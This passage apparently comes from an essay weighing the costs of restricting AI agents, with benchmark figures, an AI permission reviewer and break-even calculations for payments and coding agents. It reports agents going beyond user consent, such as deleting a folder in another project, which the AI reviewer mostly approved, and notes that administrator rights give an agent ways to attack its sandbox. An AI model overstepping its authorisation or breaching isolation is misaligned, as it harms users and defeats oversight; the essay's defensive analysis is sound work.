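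Another response is to have an AI model answer the permission prompts, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Auto mode is now the default on several subscription plans. It goes back to asking the user if the model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that it did at least as well as human review on every measure the company tested, including in a study with 1,053 paid testers. That is plausible given how many prompts people approve, but inattentive human review is a low standard for comparison.

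Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions through auto mode. In 291 calls, the agent went beyond what the user had agreed to, for example by deleting a folder in a different project. Auto mode approved 285 of these. It checks whether an action looks dangerous in itself and does not track what the user has agreed to, so it was not designed to catch them. An AI reviewer can save a user's attention, but a company that wants a firm limit on an agent's authority still needs rules that the reviewer cannot waive.

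### When a restriction pays for itself

A company can compare these costs with the losses that a restriction prevents. The restriction is worthwhile if

expected loss averted per task > (fall in task completion × value of a task) + extra computation + cost of attention

Suppose a restriction reduces task completion by 18 percentage points, about the largest loss in Boundary-Bench, and each completed task is worth $20. The lost work alone costs

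0.18 × $20 = $3.60

per attempted task, so the restriction must avert more than $3.60 of expected loss per task.

Extra computation usually adds less to the cost of restrictions than lost performance does. Under the strict policy in Boundary-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18.0 points and its computing cost rose by about 2 cents per task, for a total loss of $3.62 if each task is worth $20. Grok 4.5 lost 7.1 points, worth $1.42, and its computing cost rose by 87 cents, for a total of $2.29. The policy was therefore cheaper for Grok, even though its computing cost rose by 167%. If a task were worth only $5, the policy would be cheaper for Luna, at 92 cents compared with $1.22 for Grok.

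The time employees spend approving an agent's actions can cost more than the extra computation that restrictions require. Yan's approval group took about eight seconds per decision. For an employee whose time costs $45 an hour, that is 10 cents, so a task with ten approval requests costs an extra dollar. This is more than the strict policy added in computing costs for any of the 12 agents, and it doesn't include the time the employee needs to get back to other work.

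The calculation assumes that a failed task is worth nothing but does no harm. A wrong solution can also cost money to find and repair. In Boundary-Bench, wrong solutions made up about 37% of the additional failures on possible tasks. If each takes $10 of someone's time to find and repair, the break-even point rises from $3.60 to about $4.27.

Some limits do not belong in this calculation. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) scores an agent's possible tool calls by success, minus costs and a penalty for unsafe results. But software first removes every call the user has no authority to make, so a high score cannot bring one back. A company could similarly treat limits required by law or contract as fixed and apply the break-even test only to limits it is free to change.

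### A payments agent and a coding agent

The break-even point is the same $3.60 for every agent with these figures, but how often something has to go wrong before a restriction pays for itself depends on the size of the loss. The examples below use invented losses and assume that the restriction works whenever the agent would otherwise cause one:

| Agent and restriction | Loss averted each time | Break-even frequency |
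|---|---|---|
| Payments agent that can reach $1 million, limited to $500 | $999,500 | 1 in 278,000 tasks |
| Payments agent that can reach $10,000, limited to $500 | $9,500 | 1 in 2,600 tasks |
| Coding agent working on a copy that costs $50 to replace | $50 | 1 in 14 tasks |

For the agent that can reach $1 million, the limit is worth its cost even if a disaster would otherwise happen only once in 278,000 tasks. The company could not realistically show that its agent is safer than that, since it would need more than 800,000 independent runs without a disaster, so it should keep the limit. The limit would probably also cost much less than $3.60 per task. If only 2% of the company's payments are above $500, the completion rate falls by two percentage points, which costs 40 cents per task.

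The second row shows that restrictions can overlap. Once the agent's account holds only $10,000, the $500 limit reduces potential losses by much less but blocks just as many legitimate payments. A company that adds restrictions one at a time should calculate how much harm each new one prevents on top of those already in place.

The coding agent works on a copy of a project, and a person reviews its changes before they reach the original. If the agent ruins the copy, the company makes another. A strict policy inside the copy would be worth $3.60 only if it prevented such an accident in more than one task in 14. After about 40 trial runs without an accident, the company could conclude that accidents are probably rarer than that and drop the policy. The Boundary-Bench results suggest that giving the agent administrator rights inside the copy would restore most of the lost success.

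This answer depends on the copy being isolated. If the copy contains the password to the company's live database, or if the agent can reach the internet from it, the loss could exceed $50. Administrator rights also give the agent more ways to attack the barrier between the copy and the rest of the machine, so a virtual machine is a better choice than a container. The agent could also write flawed code that the reviewer misses. A strict policy inside the copy would not prevent that, so the money is probably better spent on the review.
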